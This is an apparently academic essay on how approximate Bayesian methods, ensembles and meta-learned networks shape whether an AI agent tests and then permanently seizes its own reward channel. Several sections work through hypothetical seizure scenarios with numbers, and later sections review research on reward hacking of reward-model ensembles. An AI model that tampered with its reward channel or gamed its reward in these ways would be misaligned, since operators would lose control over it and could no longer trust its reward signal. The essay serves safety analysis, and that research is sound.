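In a small simulation with two arms, an approximation that was too wide and one that was too narrow both did worse than exact Thompson sampling. The wide one kept exploring after it should have stopped, and the narrow one mostly picked the worse arm. The narrow one improved when the researchers updated the posterior with data from an exact sampler, so its main problem was that it didn't collect the right data. A factorized approximation showed the same pattern in a simulation with 50 arms.

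The repair is forced exploration, in which the agent picks an arm at random with a small probability at each step. This probability shrinks over time, but slowly enough that the agent tries every arm infinitely often. In the two-armed simulation it was 1 divided by the step number. Phan and colleagues prove that regret is then no longer linear if the reverse divergence stays bounded, even by a large constant. A bound on the forward divergence isn't enough, because the errors it allows persist even when the data are conclusive.

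Forced exploration would also undo the effect of the collapse on the two explanations of reward. Random actions eventually cover the camera, and the exact posterior moves to the signal hypothesis. If that posterior gave the world-state hypothesis a probability of only 1 in 10,000, an approximation that still put all its probability there would have an error of 9.2 nats. Keeping the error bounded therefore forces the approximation to follow the evidence, and the agent seizes control. The theorem assumes that the agent can try every arm repeatedly, so its guarantee does not cover a case where one of the random choices is a permanent seizure. If a test requires a long sequence of deliberate moves, random single actions might also take a very long time to complete it.

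Later work has looked for approximations that need less correction. *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective* (2025) lists samplers developed to keep regret low, including some based on variational inference and others on noisy gradient steps. *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (2026) shows that the regret at each step is at most the model's underestimate of the true best option plus its overestimate of the option the agent chose, so the model needs to be accurate about those two options. A model that is perfectly accurate about honest work can still keep the agent from its highest reward if it underestimates an option that the agent never tries.

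Measures of predictive accuracy do not detect this error. Ohn (2026), in *Fast rates in Bayesian online learning with approximate posteriors*, proves that an approximation that stays close enough to the exact posterior predicts almost as well. But when hypotheses are matched, an approximation can predict well without being close to the exact posterior. A collapsed approximation puts 30 percent of the probability in the wrong place, yet it predicts every reward in ordinary operation as well as the exact posterior does.

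*Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent that deliberately distorts its posterior by raising the likelihood of the data to a power below 1, which widens its beliefs. Sampling from this tempered posterior gives the best known regret bounds for a large class of bandit problems. In normal operation, tempering doesn't change the odds between matched explanations, because their likelihood ratio is 1 and 1 raised to any power is 1. It does weaken the evidence from accidents. With a power of one half, the earlier smudge on the lens counts as 10 to 1 evidence instead of 100 to 1, so p rises from 5 percent to 34 percent instead of 84 percent.

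### Planning as inference

Variational methods can also choose actions. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gives the standard account. The designer adds a variable to the model for whether each step was optimal, and makes the probability that it was proportional to the exponential of the reward. The agent conditions on having acted optimally throughout and infers which actions it probably took. Standard inference software can do the planning, and the resulting policy picks actions at random, favouring those with higher reward.

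O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, argue that this inference method removes the agent's motive to explore. It uses each action's average reward under the agent's beliefs, which does not reflect how unsure the agent is. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1, several others give slightly less, and the last gives either 2 or −2, which the agent thinks equally likely. The agent should try the uncertain action once and keep choosing it only if the reward is 2. But its average reward is 0, so the inference method ranks it last. With ten actions, each weighted in proportion to the exponential of five times its average reward, the agent tries the uncertain one about 0.07 percent of the time.

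O'Donoghue and colleagues found that the ideal agent's regret in this problem is 1.5 and Thompson sampling's is 2. The inference method's regret grows with the number of actions. They also point out that minimizing the reverse divergence between a policy and the probability that each action is optimal can produce a policy that never takes an action that might be best.

In the box and camera example with p at 30 percent, such a planner has no reason to run the test, like the planner that averages and ignores learning. But if it picks plans with probability proportional to the exponential of their scores, it still picks the test by chance about once in 400 choices, because the test scores only 6 less than honest work.

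*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) shows that lost correlations can also make a policy fail. Its example agent starts at one end of a chain of states. The reward at the far end is either 1 or −1, with equal probability, and each move towards it carries a tiny penalty. The only sensible plans are to leave at once or to go all the way. If the agent chooses each move separately, with probability equal to the chance that the move is optimal, it leaves with probability one half at every state. In a chain of ten moves, it reaches the end about once in 1,024 attempts. Finding a card, carrying it to the camera and holding it up is a chain of this sort.

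The repairs make the agent more inclined to explore. K-learning, which O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend, replaces the average with an optimistic score:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta Q}\big]$$

Q is the total reward if the agent acts optimally after the choice, the average is over the agent's beliefs, and β sets how optimistic the agent is. In practice, K-learning adds a bonus to actions that the agent has rarely taken. If the agent has never covered its camera, that action would therefore get the largest bonus. In the example with the uncertain action, K-learning's regret was at most 2.2.

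Its guarantees assume that the agent starts afresh in each episode, so a bad choice affects at most one episode. Permanently seizing the channel breaks this assumption. If the three plans in the worked example are treated as actions, with p at 30 percent and β at 1, seizing scores 998.8, testing 988.8 and working 600. The agent would seize the channel without testing, at a probability where even the averaging planner keeps working. As β approaches 0, the scores approach the averages of 300, 713 and 600, and testing scores highest.

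### Expected free energy

Active inference, a theory that began in neuroscience, goes further and treats perception, learning and action as a single process that minimizes free energy. Its agents choose actions that minimize expected free energy, which includes a reward for gaining information. Some proponents have presented this curiosity as a natural consequence of minimizing free energy over time.

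Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, dispute this. They derive what they consider the natural extension of free energy to future observations, the "free energy of the future" (FEF), and compare it with the expected free energy (EFE):

$$\text{FEF}=-\mathbb{E}[\ln\tilde p(o\mid x)]+\text{IG}\qquad\quad \text{EFE}=-\mathbb{E}[\ln\tilde p(o)]-\text{IG}$$

Here o is an observation, x is a hidden state of the world, p̃ describes what the agent wants, and IG is the expected information gain. The expected free energy equals the free energy of the future minus the information gain. The agent minimizes both quantities, so information counts against a plan in the free energy of the future and in favour of it in the expected free energy. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the agent is curious because the formula includes an information gain term, not because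 variational inference requires one.

The size of the penalty depends on how the designer states the agent's goal. If the goal is a preference over observations, such as a high reward, and inference is exact, the free energy of the future reduces to −E[ln p̃(o)]. Information then neither helps nor hurts, so the agent has no reason to cover its camera.

Expected free energy gives the agent a reason to test, but that reason differs from the value of information. A perfect test at p = 30 percent yields 0.61 nats. The framework defines preferences as the exponential of reward, so one unit of reward is worth one nat, and the 6 units lost by testing outweigh the information. If the designer divided every reward by 10, the loss would be 0.6 and the agent would barely be willing to test. The change of scale would not affect an exact Bayesian agent's choices. Such an agent also wouldn't give up reward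 for information that couldn't alter its choices, whereas an agent that minimizes expected free energy would do so even if it had no means of seizing anything.

Two recent papers describe how to get this behaviour from ordinary variational inference. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) adds factors called epistemic priors to the agent's model. These favour plans whose observations would change the agent's beliefs. One test environment is a T-shaped maze with a reward in one of its two arms and a cue elsewhere that reveals which. As with the card and the camera, the agent has to spend time learning where its reward is. The paper reports that the epistemic priors were enough to make the agent seek information.

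Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) find in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* that the agent needs a further correction. Plain inference conditions on future success, so it tends to assume good luck. In the box-and-camera example, the agent would infer from its high reward that the signal hypothesis was probably true and that it had probably seized the channel. With the correction, the method maximizes expected reward using a policy the agent can carry out. In three grid worlds, the full method did better than versions without either correction.

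They also distinguish between gathering information to get a clearer view of the agent's surroundings and gathering it to learn a fixed, unknown fact about how the world works. An earlier algorithm from some of the same researchers found useful actions only when those actions changed what the agent could see. Covering the camera helps only by revealing a fixed fact, so the newer method alone would be likely to identify it as useful.

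Seeking information and using it are separate abilities. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) compares planners in a maze where a cue helps only if the agent adapts its later moves to what the cue shows. Planners without a reward for information did not go to the cue, and those whose later moves could not depend on the state and context did not make full use of it. An agent of the second kind might hold a card up to its camera, see the reward follow the card, and still do the work it had already planned.

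## Ensembles and sampled hypotheses

Unlike a variational approximation, an ensemble consists of a few complete hypotheses, weighted equally, so the probability of a claim is the share of members that support it. If the members were independent draws from the exact posterior, this share would be right on average over many ensembles, but any one small ensemble would usually be wrong about the probability of an unlikely hypothesis.

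### How often an ensemble includes the signal hypothesis

Suppose the exact posterior gives the signal hypothesis a probability of 5 percent. Each independent draw misses it with probability 0.95, so all N ensemble members miss it with probability 0.95 to the power N. If exactly one member holds it, its weight in the ensemble is 1/N.

| Members | Chance that no member holds the signal hypothesis | Weight if exactly one member holds it |
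|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 20% |
| 10 | 60% | 10% |
| 20 | 36% | 5% |
| 59 | 5% | 1.7% |

An ensemble needs 59 members for a 95 percent chance of including the hypothesis. Five is a more common size.

In the worked example with 1,000 steps, the exact agent tests whenever p is above 1.5 percent, so at 5 percent it always tests. An agent that plans the same way but uses five independent draws tests only 23 percent of the time. Otherwise it is certain of the world-state hypothesis and works. When one of the five draws is the signal hypothesis, the agent values the test at 673, while the exact agent values it at 614.

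The inflated weight can also make an agent test when the exact agent would not. At p = 0.5 percent, the exact agent works without testing. But about 2.5 percent of separately drawn five-member ensembles include the signal hypothesis, and agents with those ensembles test.

The two kinds of ensemble also respond differently to an accident. The smudge on the lens, which was 100 times more likely under the signal hypothesis, raises the exact posterior probability of that hypothesis from 5 to 84 percent. If an agent applies Bayes' rule to a fixed set of five members, the probability rises from 20 to 96 percent when one member holds the signal hypothesis, but stays at 0 when none does, whatever the agent observes. Retraining the members on the new record could bring the missing hypothesis back.

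### Members trained on the same record

Members of a real ensemble usually share an architecture and a dataset, and differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the data. They are not independent draws from the posterior, so the share of members that learn the signal hypothesis need not match p. If the networks' inductive bias strongly favours one explanation of reward, every member will learn it, and the ensemble will be as certain as a point estimate.

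Suppose copying is partial, so that half the time all members share a single draw from the posterior and half the time they draw independently. At p = 5 percent, five members then miss the signal hypothesis 86 percent of the time instead of 77 percent. Fifty-nine members miss it half the time, and adding more can't bring that figure below 47.5 percent. If all five members held the signal hypothesis, the agent would seize the channel without testing. This happens 2.5 percent of the time, compared with about one time in three million for independent draws.

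Bootstrapping, a common way to make ensemble members differ, trains each member on a random sample of the record, drawn with replacement. It does not help with matched hypotheses, because every sample from ordinary operation fits both equally well, but it does affect the response to a rare accident. If the record contains one smudge, each member's sample has about a 63 percent chance of including it. Suppose every member whose sample includes the smudge adopts the signal hypothesis and the others do not. A planner that averages over five members but ignores learning would then seize the channel if at least four samples included the smudge, which would happen about 39 percent of the time.

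### Ensembles of reward models

Language-model training provides the most detailed evidence on whether separately trained networks disagree on inputs their training data don't cover. Developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then train a language model to score highly on it. The language model can raise its score by exploiting the reward model's errors, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimization. An ensemble of reward models might prevent this if its members make different errors. These ensembles help produce the reward, whereas those discussed so far represent an agent's beliefs, but both need members that disagree in unfamiliar situations.

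In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) treated a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true judge of quality. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained five much smaller reward models on those labels. The five started from the same pretrained network and used the same data, so they differed only in the random initial weights of their final layer and the order of the data. In some experiments, they reversed 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

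Researchers compared three ways of combining the scores from an ensemble of reward models: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for variance. They tested these with best-of-n sampling, in which a system generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score, using up to 12,500 answers per prompt. The ensembles improved quality over a single reward model by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. Taking the lowest score or penalizing variance removed overoptimization, but the plain average still led to overoptimization when labels were noisy.

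With reinforcement learning, the same two conservative methods reduced overoptimization, and Coste and colleagues eliminated it by adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be 20 times larger to do this, which lowered quality. Increasing the ensemble from four members to five made little difference in most cases.

In these experiments, the five reward models disagreed on many of the bad answers. When the language model was trained on their plain average with noisy labels, the variance among them grew about 2.5 times. With the variance penalty, it grew only about 20 percent. But Coste and colleagues measured quality with another reward model, so their results could not reveal errors that this model shared with the ensemble.

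Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and varied how much the ensemble members had in common. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. On familiar data, the 25 models' accuracy typically differed by about one percentage point or less. The models disagreed much more on new answers, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. Two models from different pretraining runs chose different winners from 16 candidate answers more than half the time.

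Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models. On a Reddit summarization task, they used the largest reward models with best-of-n sampling and measured how often a bigger reward model preferred the selected summary to the original system's.

| Reward signal | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five members from one pretraining run | 87.3% |
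| Five members from different pretraining runs | 90% |

Ensemble members from different pretraining runs still shared several errors. When the language model was trained to be helpful, the share of its answers that were lists rose to about half, both with the ensemble as the reward and with three of its five members individually. Only about 8 percent of answers in the human preference data were lists, and people preferred them no more often than they rejected them. On the summarization task, summaries doubled in length. When the training goal was factual accuracy, every member rewarded short summaries that left out numbers.

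Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization moves the language model's answers away from those data, where the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. Eisenstein and colleagues also scored the trained systems with a separate language model that was not trained on the preference data, and it detected more reward hacking than the evaluator that was.

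### Errors that every member shares

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a mathematical account of these failures. They treat each judge's error as the sum of a shared part c and a private part u, with all judges' private errors equally variable. For J judges, the variance of the panel's average error and the expected disagreement D are

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}\qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[D]=\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u)$$

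Averaging reduces the judges' private errors but not their shared error, while their disagreement depends only on the private errors. If five judges have a shared error variance of 1 and a private error variance of 0.1, their disagreement is 0.08 and the variance of their average error is 1.02. If they have no shared error and a private error variance of 1, their disagreement is ten times larger, at 0.8, but the variance of their average error is only 0.2.

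Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If five judges all score an answer 0.9, it may deserve 0.9, or it may deserve 0.4 and all five overrate it by 0.5. The scores are the same either way, so detecting the error requires outside evidence about quality. The agent's record of rewards in the box-and-camera problem has the same limitation.

They measure the cost of shared errors as an effective number of judges:

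$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

Here ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. In an experiment with models from three families, a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

Ensembles still helped somewhat. In another experiment, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school maths problems, and several methods picked one answer per problem. The average of five judges picked a correct answer for 10 percent of the problems, compared with 7.5 percent for the best single judge and about 37 percent for a perfect judge. The gap between the five-judge average and the best single judge was within the margin of error, and no other way of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average.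 The full panel picked correct answers slightly more often than single judges did on average, and it overrated its choices less. Afrin and Shihab caution that this is one task with one weak answer-writing model.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trains on other models' judgements, without access to correct answers. Several evaluators gave a smoother reward than one. But late in training the ensemble's reward kept rising while accuracy on maths problems fell, because the language model had found flawed reasoning patterns that most of the evaluators endorsed.

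*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a more favourable result. If a stand-in reward is close enough to the true reward, on average over the original model's answers, the gains from optimizing the stand-in carry over to the true reward. Averaging reward models helps by bringing the stand-in closer to the true reward. This is compatible with the failures, because adding members that share an error does not bring their average closer to the true reward.

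Some methods treat disagreement as a warning of reward hacking. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, shrinks the reward for an action when several networks disagree about its value, or when simulated human annotators disagree about its reward. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6 percent in tests that included simple grid worlds. Singha explicitly assumes that the error in the reward is bounded by a quantity that grows with both kinds of disagreement. By Afrin and Shihab's argument, the scores cannot confirm this assumption. The assumption would fail if all of an agent's networks had adopted the signal hypothesis, because they would agree that covering the camera brings a high reward.

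### Predictions that hang together

Even with the right mix of hypotheses in its ensemble, an agent will see the value of a test only if it predicts that the result will give it information about later rewards.

A marginal prediction is about one outcome, and a joint prediction is about several outcomes together. Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, illustrate the difference with a coin. One agent believes that each toss independently has a two-thirds chance of heads. Another believes that the coin always lands the same way, with a two-thirds chance of all heads and a one-third chance of all tails. Both agents make the same prediction for any single toss, but the first gives ten tails in a row a probability of one in 59,049, while the second gives it one in three.

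The difference between marginal and joint predictions affects what an agent should do. Wen and colleagues describe a choice among several actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. All but one give 1 at random half the time. The remaining action either always gives 1 or always gives 0, with equal probability. Every action has the same average reward, so an agent with only marginal predictions cannot tell them apart. An agent with joint predictions can see that trying the remaining action once will reveal its reward on every later step. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that tries it first and then chooses accordingly gets a total reward of about 750 on average, while one that takes only the other actions gets 500.

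Seizing the reward channel resembles the last action, because it yields reward either at every step or at none. An agent with p at 25 percent could make the correct marginal prediction that each step of seizing yields an average reward of 0.25. But if it treated the steps as unrelated, it would learn nothing about the rest of the run from a test, so it would see no reason to test.

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) measures how well common methods make predictions for one input at a time and for ten together. The benchmark uses random neural networks to create simple classification problems, trains a system on each one, and scores its predictions by their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities, so lower scores are better.

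| Method | One input | Ten inputs together |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Variational approximation | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Ensemble with random prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Sampling with noisy gradient steps | 0.122 | 0.947 |

An ordinary ensemble barely improves on a single network at joint predictions. Adding random prior functions helps much more. Each member's output then includes the output of a network whose random weights stay fixed during training, so members continue to disagree where the data do not correct them. The benefit was largest when data were scarce. Osband and colleagues also tested the methods on a decision task and found that performance was closely related to the quality of joint predictions, but not significantly related to the quality of marginal ones.

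Newer methods can imitate these better ensembles with less computation. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) describes the epinet, a small network that is attached to a standard one and takes a random vector as an extra input. Each random vector produces a different set of predictions, so one network can act as many ensemble members. According to *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023), the epinet matches the joint predictions of large ensembles with orders of magnitude less computation.

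Random prior functions could therefore make an agent more likely to test its reward channel. Ordinary data contain no information about the reward for covering the camera, so ensemble members with different random functions would tend to predict different rewards for that action. The designer may have added these functions only to help the agent explore its task.

### Keeping one member through an imagined future

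An agent that plans with an ensemble has to decide which member predicts each imagined step. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) compared two options in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. Their system, PETS, trains five networks, each on a bootstrapped sample, to predict how a simulated robot will move. It judges a plan by simulating 20 runs and averaging their rewards. One version, TS1, picks a member at random for every step of each run. Another version, TS∞, uses the same member throughout a run. Chua and colleagues point out that TS∞ matches the assumption that the true laws of motion are unknown but do not change.

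The choice between the two can determine whether a planner assigns any value to a test. Suppose one of five ensemble members represents the signal hypothesis, giving it a weight of 20 percent, and the planner can make later actions depend on what happens earlier in the imagined run.

- **One member for the whole run.** In a fifth of the imagined runs, the test favours the signal hypothesis and seizing then pays 990. In the others, the agent goes back to work and earns 594. Testing is worth 673 on average, so it beats working, which is worth 600.
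- **A new member at every step.** The member that predicted the test's result has no connection to the members that predict later steps. After a result in favour of the signal hypothesis, seizing still pays only 0.2 a step on average. The best response to either result is to work, so testing is worth 594 and the agent never tests.

When the agent uses a new ensemble member at each step, its uncertainty about a fixed fact looks like random noise. Chua and colleagues note that an agent that cannot tell the two apart might also make the opposite mistake when exploring, and keep choosing noisy actions in the hope of learning something.

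The actual PETS planner would assign the test no value under either option. It searches for the best fixed sequence of actions, carries out the first action, and then plans again, but its search does not account for the replanning. The actions it considers after a test therefore cannot depend on the result. The best sequence that starts with a test continues with working whatever the result and earns 594, while testing and then seizing is worth only 198.

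A PETS planner that predicted its own rewards would therefore behave like the planner that averages over hypotheses and ignores learning, except that its average would depend on a small sample. At p = 50 percent, averaging over the exact posterior favours honest work. With five independent draws, there is a 19 percent chance that at least four are the signal hypothesis, in which case the planner seizes. PETS uses a reward function that the designer supplies and learns only the motion, so it has no rival explanations of reward to compare.

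PETS learned a running task with 8 times fewer samples than one leading method and 125 times fewer than another. The way it assigned ensemble members to imagined steps made little difference to its performance. Ordinary practice resolved the uncertainty in those tasks, so the experiments did not show how the two ways of assigning members compare when an agent must deliberately run a test.

### Acting on one sampled hypothesis

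In Thompson sampling, the agent can draw one hypothesis from its posterior, follow the best plan for that hypothesis until the episode ends, then update the posterior and draw again. An ensemble is a simple way to approximate this, because the agent can pick one member at random for each episode.

An agent that uses Thompson sampling never runs the ten-step test, which is second best under both hypotheses. Whenever the agent draws the signal hypothesis, it seizes the channel at once. If p is 5 percent and nothing happens to change the odds, the chance of drawing the signal hypothesis at least once in 20 episodes is

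$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$$

The chance that the agent has seized passes one half in the fourteenth episode and reaches 99.4 percent after 100 episodes. The exact agent would test and seize in the first episode. Thompson sampling delays the seizure but, like a point estimate, skips the test that might have warned the operators.

If a seizure ends with the episode, it tests the signal hypothesis. If the hypothesis turns out to be false, the agent loses 600 in that one episode and never samples it again. If the seizure is permanent, the agent could lose all its future reward by acting on a hypothesis it considered 95 percent likely to be false. The averaging planner would never take this risk at p = 5 percent.

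Keeping one draw for a whole episode also lets an agent finish long chains of actions. If seizing takes ten consecutive steps that are useless under the world-state hypothesis, an agent that drew a new hypothesis at every step would complete about one attempt in ten trillion. With one draw per episode, it succeeds in 5 percent of episodes. Designers who keep the draw fixed so that an agent will explore its task thoroughly also make seizing much more likely.

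With an ensemble of five independent draws, the agent's behaviour depends on which members it got. If none of them holds the signal hypothesis, which happens 77 percent of the time, the agent never seizes. If one does, the agent picks that member in a fifth of its episodes and has a 99 percent chance of seizing within 20. Overall, about 22 percent of such agents seize within 20 episodes, and this share hardly rises afterwards. Under exact Thompson sampling, 64 percent seize within 20 episodes. An operator who watched one agent with an ensemble work honestly for 20 episodes would have good evidence that the ensemble lacks the signal hypothesis, as long as nobody retrains it. The operator would learn much less from the same record of an agent that samples from the exact posterior.

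Wen and colleagues prove a guarantee for an approximate form of Thompson sampling. The agent imagines τ results for every action, using its joint predictions, then draws a hypothesis that fits these imagined results and acts on it. With K actions that each pay 1 or 0, its total regret after T steps is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\,K\,T\ln K}+\left(\frac{K}{\sqrt{2\tau}}+\sqrt{2\epsilon}\right)T$$

Here ε is the maximum divergence, in nats, between the agent's joint predictions and the exact ones at any step. The first term is the bound for exact Thompson sampling, and the second grows in proportion to the number of steps. An error of 0.005 nats adds at most 0.1 of regret per step. Unlike the variational errors that Phan and colleagues studied, ε measures accuracy on what the agent will observe, and the bound does not require a posterior.

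The error covers the predicted results of every action, including actions the agent has never tried. It is also a forward divergence, so an ensemble gets no guarantee if the exact posterior allows a reward for covering the camera and every member rules that reward out. This is true however well the members predict the rewards of honest work.

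## Beliefs held in a network's memory

An ensemble spreads rival hypotheses over several networks, but a single network with memory can hold them all by recording how probable each one currently is. It doesn't need Bayes' rule programmed into it, because it learns from training on many tasks to turn its history of actions, observations and rewards into something that works as a posterior. In this approach, called amortized inference, the network does most of the computation during training, so updating its beliefs at each step takes little computation.

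### Uncertainty in the weights and uncertainty in the state

A recurrent network, a common kind of network with memory, combines each new input x with its previous internal state s to produce an output y and a new state:

$$y_t=f_w(x_t,s_{t-1})\qquad\qquad s_t=g_w(x_t,s_{t-1})$$

The weights w stay fixed while the network runs, but the state changes at every step. A language model's weights also stay fixed, and its memory is its context window, the text it can read when it produces the next word.

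To keep track of the box and the camera, a network needs only one number in its state, the natural logarithm of the odds on the signal hypothesis. This number represents the network's belief, and the weights determine how much each observation adds to it. If the odds are 1 to 3, the number is −1.1. An ordinary reading has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds nothing. A card slipping in front of the lens has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, so it adds 6.9 and brings the number to 5.8. The probability of the signal hypothesis, p, is then 99.7 percent.

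A developer who trains one such network has a point estimate of its weights, but the agent can still be uncertain about its reward. Whether a point estimate stops the agent from testing therefore depends on what the designer reduces to a single value. An agent that keeps only one explanation of its reward has no use for a test, but one that keeps a single setting of the weights can still value a test if those weights implement a rule for weighing both explanations.

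The two kinds of uncertainty also change at different times. Disagreement among ensemble members reflects questions the training data don't settle, and only retraining reduces it. Uncertainty in the state is about which familiar kind of situation the agent is in now, and a single observation can remove it.

### How a network learns to infer

Researchers produce such networks by meta-learning, which means training on many related tasks so that the network learns how to adapt to a new one. At the start of each episode, the training program draws a task M with probability p(M) and does not tell the network which one it drew. Training adjusts the weights to maximize the average return:

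$$\max_w\ \sum_M p(M)\,V(w;M)$$

V(w; M) is the expected return of the network with weights w in task M. After a given history, the best action has the highest average return over the tasks that could have produced that history, weighting each task by its frequency in training times the probability of the history in that task. This product is a prior times a likelihood, so the best possible network behaves like an exact Bayesian agent whose prior is the mix of training tasks.

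Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, checked whether real networks come close to this. They trained recurrent networks on 14 small tasks whose exact solutions they could calculate. Ten tasks required predicting the next observation, and four required choosing between two slot machines for 20 steps. The trained networks' behaviour was virtually indistinguishable from that of the exact agents. Separate training runs differed at first but converged on the same behaviour.

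Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' memories with the exact solutions. For machines that pay either 1 or 0, the exact agent has to remember only the number of successes and failures on each machine. They trained a small network to translate the exact agent's state into the recurrent network's state, and another to translate in the other direction. The translated states produced the right outputs in both directions. The match between the states themselves is weaker evidence, because it was often about as close for untrained networks.

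Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, had already applied the idea to harder control problems. Their system has three parts:

1. An encoder, which is a recurrent network, reads the history and outputs a bell-shaped belief over a learned variable m that stands for the unknown task.
2. A decoder predicts the states and rewards of the whole run from m, including those still to come, so that the encoder learns what its past implies about places it has not visited.
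3. A policy chooses actions from the current state and the belief about m.

After training, the agent no longer needs the decoder, and its weights stop changing. In one test, agents had to find a goal hidden in part of a grid. One agent knew the exact posterior and took learning into account when planning. It searched the possible squares systematically, and from its second episode it did as well as an agent that knew the goal's location. VariBAD reached that level in its third episode. Posterior sampling (also called Thompson sampling) needed six, because it kept picking one possible square and walking straight there, crossing the same ground again.

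VariBAD fits a bell curve using the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a combination that can collapse onto one of two rival explanations. However, the network learns what the variable m means. If the decoder maps positive m to the signal hypothesis and negative m to the world-state hypothesis, a bell curve with mean −0.52 and standard deviation 1 gives the signal hypothesis a probability of about 30 percent. A learned variable can therefore avoid the blending that occurs when a designer fits a bell curve to a fixed quantity, such as the share of reward that follows the camera.

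These agents share the exact agent's attitude to risk as well as its skill. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that an agent meta-trained in the standard way considers only its expected return and acts in new situations as if it knew its uncertainty exactly. Such an agent would give no extra weight to the chance that a test goes badly.

### What the training tasks have to contain

The prior comes from the training tasks, so the network learns to weigh the two explanations of reward only if some of those tasks distinguish between them. The table shows what the best possible network would learn from different sets of tasks if each episode had the length and payoffs of the 1,000-step worked example.

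| Training tasks | What the best network does |
|---|---|
| The agent can never cover the camera | works; training does not determine what it would do with a card |
| It can cover the camera, and reward always follows the box | works and ignores the camera |
| Reward follows the camera in 1% of tasks | works |
| Reward follows the camera in 5% of tasks | tests, then acts on the result |
| Reward always follows the camera | seizes at once |

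A physical training setup in which the agent can reach the camera belongs in the last row, because every reward arrives through the channel. The three rows above it require a simulator in which the designer decides how covering the camera affects the reward. The designer's choice of tasks then fixes the agent's prior, much as the choice of programming language does for an AIXI-style agent. Training on the second row might not be a remedy, because it teaches the network about simulated cameras, and the network might treat a real one differently.

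Even when the tasks favour testing, a network may not learn to test during training. In the 5 percent case, testing and then responding correctly earns about 614 an episode, compared with 600 for working without testing. A network that tests before it has learned to use the result earns 594, so training discourages testing until the network can respond correctly.

Zintgraf and colleagues assume that the training tasks represent the tasks the agent will face later, and they warn that inference will go wrong outside that range. The weights of an agent trained on the first row encode how to update after every event that occurred in training, which never included a card over the lens. Several networks trained on the same tasks might respond differently to the card, so the uncertainty would again be in the weights.

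### Fifty plays of an unfamiliar game

In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen argues that capable agents must learn to ask where their reward comes from, whatever their designers intend. He imagines an agent that keeps encountering new video games and plays each one 50 times. He asks how one could describe competent behaviour in the first play of a game except as testing ideas about where reward comes from.

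Suppose points in a new game come from either coins or gems, with equal probability, and each play leaves time to collect only one kind. An agent that ignores the score picks the right kind half the time, so it succeeds in 25 of the 50 plays on average. An agent that tries coins first and then follows the score averages 49.5 successes. If the agent played each game only once, both strategies would succeed half the time. Experimenting helps because the agent plays each game repeatedly, and a high average over many such games requires a policy that responds to the score.

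Critics who argue that reward is not the optimization target replied to Cohen on Twitter that a good player would start, as people do, with ideas about what counts as success in a game and revise them for the game at hand. Cohen answered that when the score measures success, looking for the cause of success and looking for the cause of reward are the same behaviour. He seems to be right within the game. Mikulik and colleagues' networks do something similar on a small scale when they try both slot machines, count the payouts and settle on one.

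### From the score to the agent's own reward channel

The argument also requires that an agent use this strategy outside games, and Cohen sees no reason why it would not. He argues that once an agent has found that the strategy works when it has to master a new setting quickly, it should at least consider the strategy elsewhere, and would find that it works there too.

Coins and gems, however, are both inside the game, and the points the player earned match the points on the screen in all 50 plays. For the score display, the games therefore belong in the first row of the table. High scores show that an agent considers many causes of points, but not that it considers a fault in the display, or a card held over it, as one of them. Cohen's step is strongest for an agent that works with a general question, such as "what causes success here?", and weakest for one that has learned many habits for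 games.

The objection weakens as training tasks become more realistic. An automatic grader that scores a programming agent's training tasks sometimes accepts a program that does not work. In those cases the two explanations predict different rewards, and the reward always matches the grader's verdict. An agent with memory that met enough of these cases would learn to expect this, as in the last row of the table, without having to generalize from games.

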